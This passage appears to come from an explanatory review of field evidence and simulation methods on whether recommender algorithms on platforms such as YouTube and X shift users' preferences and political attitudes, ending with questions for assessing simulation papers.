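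Field researchers can record exposure (the items a platform shows), consumption (the items people choose) and attitudes (their answers to survey questions). None of these is the same as the preference variable in a simulation. Attitudes come closest, but someone's answers to a survey about gun control do not show how much they would enjoy the next video about guns.

### What YouTube and X show people

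Researchers often audit a recommender with automated accounts, called sock puppets, that follow its recommendations and record them. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews several such audits of YouTube. In 2023, Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 sock puppets and argued that YouTube directed right-wing users to ideologically extreme content, but the videos became only slightly more extreme as the accounts followed one recommendation after another.

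In 2024, Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave bots the viewing histories of real people. When a bot with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, YouTube's recommendations quickly stopped reflecting that history. A recommender that adapts this quickly would be less likely to trap a user after an early mistake than those in some of the earlier models. Because bots have no tastes, the study shows how the recommender adapts but not how a person would.

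Liu and colleagues also measured the extremity of video transcripts and found that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate recommendations. They collected these recommendations without using personal viewing histories, so personalized recommendations could differ.

The evidence from X is more direct because it comes from real users' feeds. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the platform's algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The experiment lasted about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Several hundred participants also ran a browser extension that captured the first 100 posts they would see under each setting.

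The algorithm showed more entertainment than the chronological feed (52 percent of posts versus 42) and far less from news organizations (11 percent versus 27). It also showed somewhat more conservative content, and the effect on one-sidedness differed by party. Among Democrats, conservative posts rose from 5.4 to 9.3 percent of political content, so their political feeds became a little more mixed. Among Republicans and Independents, the share rose from 52.4 to 54.2 percent. A recommender that only matched each user's politics would have shown Democrats fewer conservative posts. But the algorithm favored political activists from each user's own side, which made that part of the feed more one-sided.

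### Extreme recommendations that few people choose

Records of what people watch seem to conflict with the more alarming audits. In research that Liu and colleagues describe, viewers often reached YouTube videos through links on other websites, and consumption of extreme channels was fairly rare. People who watched those channels tended to subscribe to them already.

*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) addressed the conflict by simulating users who value items differently and a recommender that learns from their choices. Users who blindly followed recommendations ended up at niche, extreme content, but users who could choose rarely picked it because they valued it little. The recommender could then learn to show it less.

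An invented example shows how much a bot's viewing can differ from a typical viewer's. Suppose extreme videos make up 2 percent of a catalogue but one in ten of every viewer's recommendations. A bot that picks recommendations at random has an 88 percent chance of watching at least one extreme video in 20 steps. A typical viewer who follows the logit choice model with β = 1, and values an extreme video 3 units less than the others, picks one only 0.55 percent of the time. The recommender shows extreme videos at five times their share of the catalogue, yet this viewer watches them about a quarter as often as someone picking from the catalogue at random.

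A viewer who values the extreme video 3 units more than the other videos, however, picks it from the same list 69 percent of the time. If one viewer in a hundred has this preference, these viewers account for more than half of all extreme viewing. Average consumption can therefore be low even when a few people watch a lot of extreme content.

Preferences never change in this example, so it explains a gap between exposure and consumption but doesn't show whether preferences drift. Recommendations that users ignore can cause drift if mere exposure changes preferences, but not if only clicks do.

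Unlike simulations, logs from real platforms record changes in users' behavior but not what caused them. In a 2020 study of 349 YouTube channels, Ribeiro and colleagues found that people who commented on less extreme channels were more likely to comment on "alt-right" channels later. That pattern could come from recommendations, changing tastes, or tastes these commenters already had.

### What people choose from slanted recommendations

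To separate these causes, Liu and colleagues built a site that resembled YouTube and controlled its recommendations. They ran three experiments in 2021 and 2022, one on gun control and two on the minimum wage, and analyzed data from 6,044 participants. Each person watched a starting video and then chose up to four more, each from a list of four. Two videos in a balanced list took the same side as the one the person had just watched, compared with three in a slanted list. Participants who already held liberal or conservative views on the issue started with a video from their own side.

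Slanted lists raised the share of own-side videos that people chose by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Such an increase can occur even if people have no preference for their own side. Someone who picks at random from slanted lists stays with the previous video's side 75 percent of the time, so the chance of matching the starting video's side is 75 percent at the first choice, then 63, 56 and 53 percent at the next three. The average is about 62 percent, 12 points more than with balanced lists.

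People favored their own side, but only by 4 to 5 points more than if they had picked at random. Some may not have known which side they were choosing. In a separate test, participants judged a video's politics from the recommendation page better than chance, but liberal videos about gun control were particularly hard to recognize.

Slant did not always increase engagement. In one experiment, it added 7.3 minutes to the viewing time of moderates who started with a liberal video, but in another it cut 4.9 minutes from the viewing time of moderates who started with a conservative one. The average session lasted 23 minutes, so both effects are large. Maximizing viewing time would have favored slanted lists in the first case and balanced lists in the second, whereas many simulations assume that closer agreement always increases engagement.

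Field evidence on whether recommenders make people more alike is mixed. Barlacchi and colleagues cite Lee and Hosanagar, who found that recommendations widened what individuals explored while concentrating demand across the population. They also cite Anderson and colleagues and Holtz and colleagues, who found that recommendations reduced the diversity of what people listened to. The political experiments do not settle the question because they compare average choices, not the overlap between users. If everyone's feed gains the same amount of entertainment, for example, users may become more alike, or each may get a different kind.

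### Effects that outlast the recommendations

A small change to recommendations can affect behavior for weeks. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analyzed a field experiment that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran in the spring of 2022. For eight days, the platform ranked clips higher if they showed celebrities urging viewers to go to sleep. The boost applied only between 1 and 5 a.m., and only until the user had received one such clip. In a sample of 200,000 users, half of whom were eligible for the boost, about 18 percent of eligible users received a clip, compared with 2 percent of the others.

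The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. While it ran, the treatment group's late-night use was 14.75 percent higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18 percent higher. Total use stayed about 1 percent higher for six more weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

Luo and colleagues think the platform had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity content. In their account, responses to the clips corrected the recommender's estimate, and it then gave those users feeds that suited them better. If so, consumption changed for weeks because the recommender's estimates improved, while the users' preferences stayed the same.

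Several findings fit this account. The treatment group's feeds shifted toward categories that tend to appear alongside celebrity content. Time spent on live streams, which a different system selects, did not change. Users also watched a larger share of the videos they received in almost every category, possibly because of better matching.

However, a stronger late-night habit could also make people watch more of what they receive, and the study did not measure preferences. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, celebrity content's share of recommendations was only 0.6 percent higher in relative terms than in the control group, compared with 3.9 percent for games. The effect on celebrity recommendations appeared largest among users who had previously received a moderate amount of this content, as the theory predicts, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

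The reported standard errors are also too small, because the main analysis treats each day of a user's activity as an independent observation even though the same person's days resemble one another. Even if each user's eight campaign days were identical, the correct standard errors would be less than three times as large, and the rise in use would still be clear. The small shifts in content over the following eight weeks are less certain.

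On X, the lasting change came through the accounts people followed. When Gauthier and colleagues moved users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, those users became more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.05 to 0.32). They then compared the chronological feeds that users in each group had, or would have had, after the experiment. Posts from conservative accounts were 9.0 percentage points more common in the feeds of those who had used the algorithm (2.6 to 15.5).

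Switching off a recommender does not recreate the no-recommender baseline, because users keep the subscriptions they acquired while it was on. A simulation can model this by giving each user a follow list that recommendations can add to and that keeps supplying content after the recommender stops.

### Whether attitudes follow

The changes in consumption on Liu and colleagues' site rarely led to changes in policy attitudes. The researchers measured attitudes on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and each experiment could reliably detect effects of between 0.02 and 0.04. Two of 12 comparisons between slanted and balanced recommendations were statistically significant. Both came from the largest experiment and showed that people who started with a conservative video about the minimum wage became slightly more conservative with slanted recommendations. The effects were 0.03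 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates.

These results concern a small difference in viewing, since a 12-point increase over four choices is only about half a video per person. Liu and colleagues tested a stronger treatment in a fourth experiment, in which 1,032 people watched fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage. Sequences that grew more extreme did not change attitudes more than sequences that stayed at the same level. Moderates who watched a conservative sequence did end up somewhat more conservative than those who watched a liberal one, so the measure could detect persuasion.

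Content chosen for its hostility had a clearer effect. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that reordered the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 election campaign. It is a preprint of a study that *Science* published in 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that sent each post to a language model, which checked for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile.

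After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts down for one group and inserted more of them for another. Each group had its own control group. A week later, participants rated their feelings toward the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Moving hostile posts down raised the average rating by about 2 points, and adding them lowered it by a similar amount.

The two treatments behind these effects changed exposure to hostile posts by quite different amounts. Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 11 percent, or very roughly 17, were hostile. One treatment cut that exposure by 91 percent, or about 15 posts a day, and the other raised it by 23 percent, or about four. The intervals are too wide to conclude that each added post had a larger effect than each removed one.

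The table sets these results beside those from X's own algorithm.

| Experiment | People | Length | Effect on attitudes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, slanted against balanced lists | 6,044 | About 23 minutes | Mostly undetectable, with two effects of 0.03 and 0.05 on a 0–1 scale |
| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | 727 | 7 days | 2.11 points warmer toward the other party (0.15 to 4.06) |
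| Piccardi and colleagues, more hostile posts | 529 | 7 days | 2.48 points colder (0.17 to 4.79) |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm switched on | 1,206 | About 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on issues (0.04 to 0.21) |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm switched off | 3,759 | About 7 weeks | 0.02 standard deviations more conservative (about −0.03 to 0.06) |

The last interval is calculated from the published p-value. It is narrow enough to rule out a reversal as large as the effect of switching the algorithm on.

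The algorithm on X shifted users' views in one direction, whereas greedy recommenders in many simulations move users toward both extremes. For example, users who switched to the algorithm were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample was too small to test this difference reliably, but if it is real, the two sides moved apart on issues. Yet the algorithm had no detectable effect on partisanship or on affective polarization, which is hostility toward the other party.

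Piccardi and colleagues did change feelings toward the other party, and in a much shorter time. Their intervention targeted hostile posts, whereas X's algorithm changed many kinds of content and raised the share of political posts by only about 4 points. A simulation with a single opinion variable cannot represent both outcomes, because the X experiment moved opinions on issues without detectably changing hostility, while Piccardi and colleagues changed hostility directly.

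Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. A greedy recommender that maximized engagement would therefore tend to show more hostile posts as it showed more politics, without favoring hostile political posts over moderate ones. Neither treatment had a statistically significant effect on reposts, likes or time spent on the site.

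Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms found even less. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues' summary of the 2023 results, the change substantially altered political content and reduced engagement but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. Nyhan and colleagues also reported in 2023 that like-minded sources supplied much of what people saw on Facebook but did not polarize them.

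Gauthier and colleagues offer an explanation for why the Meta experiment did not change attitudes. The experiment only switched the algorithm off, and by then the algorithm had already influenced whom people followed. Switching it off on X did not change attitudes either.

This explanation has a weakness, because different users experienced each switch. About three quarters of participants were already using the algorithmic feed, which is X's default. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more educated, and used X more often. Adjusting for such differences left the results much the same, but people who deliberately choose their feed may also react differently to a new one in ways the survey did not capture.

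### What a short experiment can miss

A rule that causes large drift over months can have an effect too small to detect in one session. Under the opinion rule from the first section, each video moves the viewer a fraction α of the way toward its stance. We can apply this rule to Liu and colleagues' design by assuming that every video's stance is 0 or 1 and that viewers pick at random. If α is 0.1, slanted lists leave viewers about 0.037 further toward their own side than balanced lists do. The experiments should often have detected an effect of that size, so their mostly null results are evidence against a pull that strong. If α is 0.01, the difference is less than 0.005, which the experiments could not have detected.

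Yet an α of 0.01 is enough for substantial drift. A user who starts with an opinion of 0.6 and watches only videos at 1 reaches about 0.85 after 100 videos. If the user is also anchored, so that each step closes a tenth of the distance back to the initial opinion, they never get past 0.64. Researchers could not distinguish these two rules using a 23-minute session.

Longer experiments narrow this gap but don't close it. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the X experiment's researchers works, suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. Effects can also fade. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, participants whose reordered feed contained fewer hostile posts reported less anger while using it, but not in the survey afterwards. That survey took place the day after the experiment, so it does not show whether the change in warmth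 lasted.

An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If 2 percent of viewers moved up by 0.5 on the 0–1 attitude scale and nobody else moved, the average would rise by 0.01, too little for Liu and colleagues to detect. They looked for differences by age, education, political interest and YouTube use and found none, but a susceptible minority might not share any of these characteristics.

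Most participants had also used recommenders for years before the experiments began. If their preferences had already settled near a fixed point, further exposure would change them little, even if the original drift had been large. In a simulation, this would be like starting to measure at step 1,000. New users, or people who have avoided algorithmic feeds, are more informative about the early steps.

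Finally, randomizing individual users leaves most of the platform unchanged. Creators still make videos for the whole audience, so the experiments cannot show what happens when creators adapt to a different recommender. On the Chinese platform, the control group's recommendations may also have changed, because the recommender learns from everyone's behavior. Luo and colleagues point out that this would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

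### Planning recommenders in use

The experiments so far compared feeds, lists or individual posts, and none varied how far ahead a recommender plans. Outsiders also cannot generally tell how much weight a commercial system gives to later engagement. Effects on YouTube or X therefore cannot be attributed to either planning or myopic recommendation.

In *RecoMind*, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues at Pinterest (2025) report a live test of a reinforcement-learning recommender against a conventional myopic one on a video streaming platform. They say large-scale deployments of reinforcement learning are still scarce, because letting an untrained program experiment on real users would worsen their experience and a catalogue of hundreds of millions of items is hard to explore.

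They got around the first problem by using the existing recommender as a simulator, since it already predicted how a user would respond to an item from a summary of the user's interests and the user's recent interactions. The planner recommended an item, the existing recommender predicted the response, and the simulator added both to the list of recent interactions before the next recommendation. The planner started as a copy of the existing recommender and used Q-learning to estimate total reward over the session. It usually picked the item with the highest estimate, but sometimes explored by drawing from a short list of promising ones.

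In the live test, the planner increased the number of videos that people watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81 percent. Among sessions with at least ten interactions, it increased session depth by 4.71 percent. The second figure is harder to interpret because a recommender can affect which sessions reach ten interactions.

As in the simulations, the gain in engagement could come from faster learning or less boredom instead of changed tastes. The training method also limited what the planner could learn to exploit, because the summary of a user's interests stayed fixed throughout each simulated session and the reward ended when the user left. The planner could learn that one video makes the next more appealing, but it received no reward for changing tastes in ways that would increase engagement the following month. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, training hid most of the incentive to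 cause lasting drift, though engineers could reveal it again by choosing between versions of the planner based on several weeks of engagement.

Ben Ayed and colleagues emphasize measures of engagement, and none of the field experiments here compares people's preferences under myopic and planning recommenders. The experiments therefore don't directly support or contradict the prediction that planning increases drift.

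Researchers could test the effect of planning directly by training two versions of the same recommender, one with a discount factor of 0, and surveying each version's users before and after several months of use. Suppose planning added a shift in attitudes a tenth as large as the one caused by switching on X's algorithm, or 0.012 standard deviations. An 80 percent chance of detecting this would require about 109,000 people in each group, or fewer if their earlier answers predicted their later ones well. Large platforms run engagement tests on that scale, but academic researchers could hardly recruit so many people without a platform's cooperation.

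## Judging what a simulation supports about a platform

Without field experiments on planning, the case that it changes real people's preferences rests on simulations. An argument from a simulation to a platform has four premises:

- The simulated users respond to content roughly as people do.
- The simulated recommender works enough like the deployed one.
- The result survives plausible changes to both.
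- Influences missing from the simulation, such as friends, news and the option to leave, do not swamp or reverse it.

These premises need the least support when the claim is only that an effect is possible. They need more when the claim is that one recommender causes more of the effect than another, and the most when the claim is about how large the effect is.

### What each claim requires

*Simulation as Experiment*, a 2021 critique by Amy Winecoff and three colleagues at Princeton, contrasts two kinds of model. In the 1950s, the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working hydraulic model of San Francisco Bay to test whether a proposed dam would improve the water supply. They calibrated it with measurements from the bay, and their tests suggested that the dam would not help and would do severe ecological damage.

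Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, by contrast, doesn't resemble any real city. Its simulated residents have only one preference, for neighbors like themselves, which is enough to produce segregated neighborhoods. Winecoff and colleagues see this simplicity as the model's strength because it isolates one cause.

Most simulations of preference drift are closer to Schelling's model. Kasirzadeh and Evans, for example, showed that a planner could learn to exploit partisan reactions to opposing articles. This could happen on a platform only if some people react this way and the deployed recommender can learn to exploit the reaction. The reaction doesn't have to be common.

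A claim that planning recommenders cause more drift than myopic ones needs more support, although some errors affect both equally. If simulated users change twice as fast as people, the simulation may exaggerate drift under both recommenders but still rank them correctly. But an error about whether users engage more or less after changing can reverse the ranking, as the example with jaded users showed.

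A claim about size requires something like the calibrated model of the bay. The researcher has to know how strongly content affects people and how much real time a simulated step represents. A hundred steps could represent a few evenings if each step is a video, or several months if each step is a visit.

Yao and colleagues argue that modeling people realistically is at least as hard as building a good recommender, so they use artificial users, such as one who always accepts the top recommendation, to find out what a recommender does in extreme cases. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, add that ordinary tests on recorded data also simulate users, but leave the assumptions about them unstated. These are good reasons to use simple models to find possible effects, but they don't justify drawing conclusions about people from the size of an effect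 in such a model.

### Different users, same clicks

Logs are a poor check on whether simulated users change as real people do. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) note that when a recommender keeps learning, it is hard to know whether it has learned about its users, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

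Suppose a platform repeatedly shows people videos about politics. In one version of the example, each person has a fixed chance of clicking, and these chances are evenly spread between 0 and 1 across the population. In the other version, everyone starts with a 50 percent chance, and their own responses change it. After k clicks in n showings, the chance of another click is

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

With changing tastes, someone who clicks on the first video has a two-thirds chance of clicking on the second. The chance is the same with fixed tastes, because the people who click on the first video are mostly people who like politics. The probabilities also match at every later step, so any sequence of clicks is as likely in one version as in the other. Statisticians know this equivalence from a model called Pólya's urn.

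No amount of data from these logs could distinguish the two versions. Checking whether the order of past clicks matters would not help, because in both versions only the number of clicks matters. Yet after 20 showings, the average person's chance of clicking has moved by about 24 percentage points in one version and not at all in the other, so the estimated drift depends entirely on which user model the researcher assumes.

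Recorded ratings can also mislead because they can change even if the underlying preferences do not. Adomavicius and colleagues describe simulations in which users see the system's predicted rating beside an item and adjust their own rating toward it.

Knowing the update rule would make the problem easier. Dean and Morgenstern prove that, under biased assimilation, noise-free ratings can generally identify a user's initial preference among nearby possibilities if the items shown cover every dimension of taste. The calculation requires the exact rule and step size, and they leave open how to estimate unknown rules from data. A greedy recommender that keeps showing similar items also won't cover every dimension.

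### An experiment that can separate them

A platform could randomize part of the feed and later show everyone the same items. For example, it might spend a month filling one slot in ten with politics videos for a random half of its users and with cooking videos for the rest. After a break of several weeks to let boredom fade, it would show both groups the same test videos in the same order.

The two groups should click on the politics videos at different rates if exposure changes tastes, but equally often if tastes are fixed, whatever the recommender has learned in the meantime. If the extra exposure raises the click rate from 30 to 33 percent, the platform would need about 3,800 independent responses in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It should also keep clicks on the randomized videos out of the recommender's data, or the rest of the feed will change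 in response to them.

This experiment would show no effect in the example with the two-thirds chance, even if tastes change, because clicks raise people's interest as much as refusals lower it and the average stays at 50 percent. To detect the change, the platform would also have to randomize consumption, perhaps by playing one politics video automatically for some users. If watching it has the same effect as choosing it, these users' chance of clicking on the next one rises to two thirds if tastes change and stays at one half if they don't.

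Companies have measured lasting changes in behavior. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe Google's experiments on whether people become more or less likely to interact with ads on its search page. They expect much of the method to suit questions outside advertising. Researchers who can't randomize can look for accidental variation. *No data?* (2020) uses an online vehicle marketplace where recommendations changed as vehicles sold, so shoppers with similar tastes saw different ones. Researchers can use this variation to estimate how recommendations affect browsing, but they would still need a later test to measure lasting change.

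In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) fixed the order of items in advance, so that no recommender was learning from the ratings. They had 78 people rate the same 50 comics, ten from each of five series, on a nine-point scale. One group saw the series in rotation, and the other saw each series in a block of ten. If enjoyment didn't depend on earlier comics, each series should have had the same average rating in both groups. For three of the five series, the average was higher in rotation, by 0.29 to 0.57 points.

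People who read comics daily rated all five series higher in blocks, while less frequent readers rated them higher in rotation. If this difference is real, a single update rule would be wrong about one of these groups. But each combination of reader type and sequence had only 16 to 23 people, so a few generous raters could raise the scores for every series. The published intervals also treat one person's ratings as independent, so they are probably too narrow. The experiment is evidence that order affects enjoyment within half an hour, but it can't show whether anyone's taste had changed by the next day.

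### Recommenders and influences missing from the simulation

Researchers can check the simulated recommender more directly than the simulated users if the platform cooperates. Yao and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, ran their simulated users on a large production recommender as well as on one trained with public film ratings. Academic researchers usually have to build their own recommenders, and *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) points out that these are often rating predictors that weren't designed for a specific platform.

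The most important detail about a planner is which later rewards it counts. Pinterest's planner, for example, counts rewards only until the session ends, so a simulation that counts engagement months later would exaggerate that planner's incentive to change users' tastes.

Adomavicius and colleagues list forces that a simulation could add, including social networks, new competitors, loss of trust after bad recommendations, and limits on how long users and items stay in the system. Some forces mainly dilute the recommender's effect. Suppose that at each step a user's opinion moves 2 percent of the way toward recommended content and 8 percent of the way toward news and friends. The opinion settles at

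0.2 × average recommended position + 0.8 × average position of everything else.

If a planner's content averages 0.9 and a myopic recommender's averages 0.6, their users end up only 0.06 apart instead of 0.3. The planner still moves users further, so the ranking of the two recommenders holds even though the size of the difference does not.

Forces that react to the recommender can change the comparison between recommenders. If each opposing article in the simplified version of Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation also made about 7 percent of partisan users leave for good, provoking these users would no longer increase total clicks over 30 steps, and a well-trained planner would stop provoking them. Researchers should therefore add such forces before others.

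### Small choices that reverse a result

Winecoff and colleagues needed months to replicate two simulations, even though both papers described their methods in detail. One was Chaney and colleagues' study of homogenization, which paired each user with the most similar other user and measured how much their consumption overlapped. Chaney's team chose the pairs using the recommender's current estimates of users' tastes. Winecoff's team at first used the users' true tastes, a difference of one line in hundreds of lines of code.

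With the original pairs, every recommender made users more alike than an ideal recommender would, but when the pairs were based on true tastes, two of the recommenders made users less alike than the ideal one did. Each result was an average over 400 runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The original measure pairs people whom the recommender rates as similar. Such people get similar lists, so some of their overlap comes from the pairing itself. When people are instead paired by similar true tastes, high overlap may only mean that both are getting what they want. Neither result supports the simple claim that recommenders make people more alike.

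Winecoff and colleagues also compare four studies of "filter bubbles", in which users see an increasingly narrow range of content. Chaney and colleagues and Mansoury and colleagues attribute the problem to the feedback loop, while Jiang and colleagues and a 2020 study by Aridor, Goncalves and Sikdar attribute it to users' own preferences and behavior. The studies differ in their users, items, recommenders and measures, so nobody can tell which difference explains the disagreement. Winecoff and colleagues recommend common measures, standard implementations and open code. Researchers have since kept using several tools, and *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) names five simulation environments.

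The same criticism applies to studies of planning. The simulations by Carroll and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh and Evans have little in common, so neither can confirm the other's estimate of how much preferences change. But a planner learned to change preferences under two very different update rules, and together these results are stronger evidence that this is possible than either study alone.

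### Finding where a result holds

In *Multiversal Simulacra*, Michael Ekstrand recommends changing a simulation's assumptions and running it again. Getting the assumptions exactly right matters less if the result holds across plausible ones, but researchers should treat the result as highly tentative if modest changes alter it.

The earlier two-state example, with balanced and extreme items, shows what such a study can find. Let k multiply both probabilities of becoming extreme, so that it acts as a step size. Let a be the probability that an extreme user becomes neutral again at each step, whatever they see, so that it acts as an anchor. The myopic recommender still shows neutral users balanced items. Repeating the earlier calculation, the planner shows them extreme items when

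γ > 1 / (1 − a + 0.52k).

The table gives the discount factor above which planning adds drift.

| Step size k | a = 0 | a = 0.1 | a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.97 | Never |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.86 | Never |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

Suppose a researcher starts with k = 1, no anchor and a discount factor of 0.9. Planning still adds drift if they either halve the step size or raise the anchor to 0.3, but it adds none if they do both. They would miss this if they changed only one setting at a time.

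The gap between the two recommenders also depends on noise and item supply. With k = 1, a = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the long-run share of extreme users is 67 percent under the planner and 17 percent under the myopic recommender. If both pick at random 10 percent of the time, the gap shrinks from 50 to 43 percentage points. If the catalogue instead gains balanced items that neutral users click 70 percent of the time rather than 60, the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.94 and the gap disappears.

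For a larger simulation, researchers can find the boundary by experiment:

1. Before running anything, define the finding and the smallest difference that would count, such as users ending up at least 0.05 further from the random baseline under planning than under greed.
2. Choose ranges for the discount factor, step size, anchor, noise and item supply. Use evidence about people and platforms where it exists, and wide ranges where it doesn't.
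3. Vary the settings together. Five values of each would give 3,125 combinations, so it is cheaper to draw a few hundred at random and add more near the boundary.
4. Train both recommenders again for every combination, with several random seeds. A planner trained on fast-changing users may behave badly with slow-changing ones simply because it learned the wrong policy.
5. Repeat the study with another update rule and another choice model, since no step size turns biased assimilation into mere exposure.
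6. Publish the code and the region where the finding holds, including where it fails or reverses.

Settings that seem unrelated to taste can also affect a simulation's results. In a simulation in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, changing only how often people visited altered their long-run preferences. When one user rarely visited, the recommender had too little data to distinguish that user from another with similar attributes, so it gave both similar recommendations and their tastes became similar. When it had enough data to tell them apart, it recommended different items and their tastes diverged.

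The share of settings in which a finding holds depends on which settings are included, so it is not the probability that the finding holds on a platform. At a discount factor of 0.9, planning adds drift in nine of the table's 12 combinations, but in six of nine if the last row is left out. The table is still useful because a later measurement of how strongly people return to their old tastes could show which column applies. A study with one group of settings fills only one cell of such a table, and Carroll and colleagues chose their settings so that a planner could gain from manipulation.

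### Questions to ask of a paper

- Does the paper claim that drift is possible, that one recommender causes more of it, or that it has a particular size?
- What evidence about people supports the update rule, and does that evidence concern lasting tastes or momentary enjoyment?
- How do the simulated users react to content they dislike, and do they engage more or less after they change?
- Do the recommenders differ only in how far ahead they plan, and did both train until they stopped improving?
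- Where would the same users have ended up with random recommendations, or with none?
- Does the measure track preferences, or only what users see and click?
- How much real time does one step represent?
- Can users leave, and does anything besides the recommender influence them?
- Which combinations of settings did the researchers try, and where did the finding fail?
- Would another reasonable definition of the outcome reverse the conclusion?
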